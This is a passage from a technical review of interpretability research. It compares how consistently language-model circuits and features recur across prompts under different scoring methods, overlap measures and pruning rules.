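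Differences in content probably also help explain the 2–5% reuse on the science questions, which draw on many different facts. The similar figure for logical expressions is less informative. The model got 51% of these right, about what guessing between the two possible answers would give, so it may not have had a consistent method for solving them.

### Two scoring methods find different nodes

Which nodes recur also depends on how researchers score them. Relevance patching multiplies the change in a node's activation by a modified gradient. To compute this gradient, it treats attention patterns and normalization as constants, much as attribution graphs do, and replaces each nonlinear activation function with a fixed multiplier. Integrated gradients uses ordinary gradients, so it can also detect effects that work by changing where the model attends.

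On the same task and model, the two methods' consensus sets had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons. If the two sets are the same size, they share about 37% of their heads and blocks and 28% of their neurons. With integrated gradients, the sets of heads and blocks for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so changing the scoring method altered these circuits more than changing the task did.

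Much of the difference is in the kind of node selected. With integrated gradients, the circuits for Gemma-2-2B consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, while with relevance patching more than half of the nodes were attention heads. The relevance patching circuits were also in later layers.

The two methods agree much better on how consistent the circuits are. In the study of Gemma-2-2B, their reuse figures had a correlation of 0.92, and both found that features are reused about as often as neurons and far less often than heads and blocks. The finding that features recur little is therefore more secure than any list of the features that do recur. A feature can appear on 90% of prompts because it matters on all of them, or because a scoring method overestimates its importance in the same way each time.

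### Evidence for a shared core

Some work with attribution graphs gives more evidence that features recur. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built graphs that explain a probe's score instead of the next word. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, from a model's activations. For each of four concepts, they built graphs for 100 prompts and used the features present in each graph to predict how confidently the probe would classify that prompt. The most predictive features appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues interpret this as a stable core surrounded by features that vary.

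The result is compatible with low reuse. A feature can't appear in more than 100% of graphs, so where the ratio is 21, a random feature appears in fewer than 5% of them. If one feature appears in 3% of graphs, a feature 13 times as common still appears in only 39%, which is below a 50% consensus threshold. The comparison also favours common features, because a feature that appears on one prompt in 100 can't do much to predict the other 99.

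Some of the recurring features also seem to reflect the choice of prompts more than the concept being studied. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative film reviews. Palit and colleagues suggest that it detects the kind of text rather than its sentiment. A feature for reasoning appeared in 71 graphs of reasoning prompts and in none of the graphs of simpler factual questions, but it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may be responding only to the wording of the reasoning questions.

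Birardi and Paulo measured overlap directly. For each state, product, book character or painting, they generated five differently worded prompts with the same answer and made an attribution graph for each. They describe the results as overlap between different wordings. However, the number of pairs on every task is exactly the number of pairs of different subjects, such as 1,225 for 50 states, so the figures more likely compare the features found for different subjects:

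| Task | Overlap, all layers | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 |
| Founder of a product's company | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 |
| Author of a book character | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 |
| First name of a painting's artist | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 |

The overlap is lower in late layers on every task. This fits the result for naming the recipient, since early features often respond to words that many prompts of a task share, while late features promote a particular answer. Under different wordings, the same feature was most active on the same token in 85–98% of comparisons, but this doesn't show how many features recur.

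Birardi and Paulo found 148 features in both the Dallas and Oakland graphs, 55 only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland graph. Their automatic method gave 119 of the shared features the same label in both graphs, and these held about half of each graph's influence. The other 29 got different labels. For example, 15 were labeled "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph. A consensus graph would keep these 15 features but would need a more general label for them, such as "say a state capital". The two graphs are unusually similar, at about the 93rd percentile for the state prompts.

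The third study, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), examined how models store and use facts from conversations. For the fact-extraction step, the researchers made 200 attribution graphs with Qwen-3 8B. Graphs of prompts from the same category had an average overlap of 0.276, compared with 0.153 for prompts from different categories. The content of a prompt therefore affects which features appear, even though the instructions and required output format are always the same.

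Mao and colleagues also counted how often each feature ranked among a graph's top 20. The median count was 1, but the ten most frequent features each made the top 20 in at least 76 of the 200 graphs (38%). These ten form a clear core, though a feature could be among them and still miss a 50% cutoff.

They set the ten most frequent features to zero on new prompts and compared the fall in the probability of the model's preferred word with the fall after zeroing random features from the same layers. For extracting facts, the difference between the two falls was 0.224 in the 8-billion-parameter model and rose to 0.358 when they zeroed the top 100, so less frequent features mattered too. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, some features appeared on all 200 prompts, but zeroing the top ten had no detectable effect.

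### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Jaccard overlap measures how similar two graphs are, whereas reuse depends on how many features pass a fixed cut-off across all the graphs. In two made-up cases, they point in opposite directions:

| How often features appear | Overlap of two graphs | Reuse at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature appears in a random 40% of graphs | 0.25 | 0% |
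| 20% of each graph's features appear in every graph, and the rest in only one | 0.11 | 20% |

Reuse could therefore be zero even with the overlap of 0.276 from Mao and colleagues. If each state counts as one prompt, reuse must be above zero for the state capitals, where the overlap is 0.465. At that overlap, two states with equally many features share about 63% of them, which is impossible if every feature appears for fewer than half of the states. At least about 27% of the average state's features would have to pass the 50% rule, which is well above the 2–5% for the science questions but below the 41% for addition.

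The prompts probably explain much of the remaining difference. The state prompts all ask for the capital of a state, while two science questions may share almost no words. None of the overlap figures seems to come from prompts that differ only in wording. Comparing such prompts would be the fairest test of whether a model uses the same features for the same problem.

Li and Subramani's contrasting prompts also remove some of what a task's prompts have in common, because a feature that is equally active on both versions gets no score. An attribution graph can include such a feature on every prompt, which raises the overlap. The higher figure from attribution graphs therefore covers all the inputs to the answer, whereas Li and Subramani's covers what distinguishes that answer from another.

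The number of nodes kept per prompt also differs. Birardi and Paulo typically keep 200–700 features that account for 95% of a graph's influence, and Mao and colleagues keep about 2,100 after pruning to 80%. A cutoff based on share of influence lets the graph's size vary with the prompt, while the top-10% rule always keeps 10%, even if only a few features matter. The two rules could give different overlaps between prompts for the same measured effects.

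Merging token positions before pruning rather than after can change how often a feature seems to recur. Li and Subramani add up a node's scores over all tokens before choosing the top 10%. In an attribution graph, pruning treats each token separately, and a researcher who then ignores positions counts a feature as present if it survives at any token. If a feature has an independent 20% chance of surviving at each of five tokens, it will be present in 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of graphs and pass a 50% threshold for the consensus set. If positions are kept separate, the same feature becomes five nodes, each present in 20% of graphs, and none of them passes.
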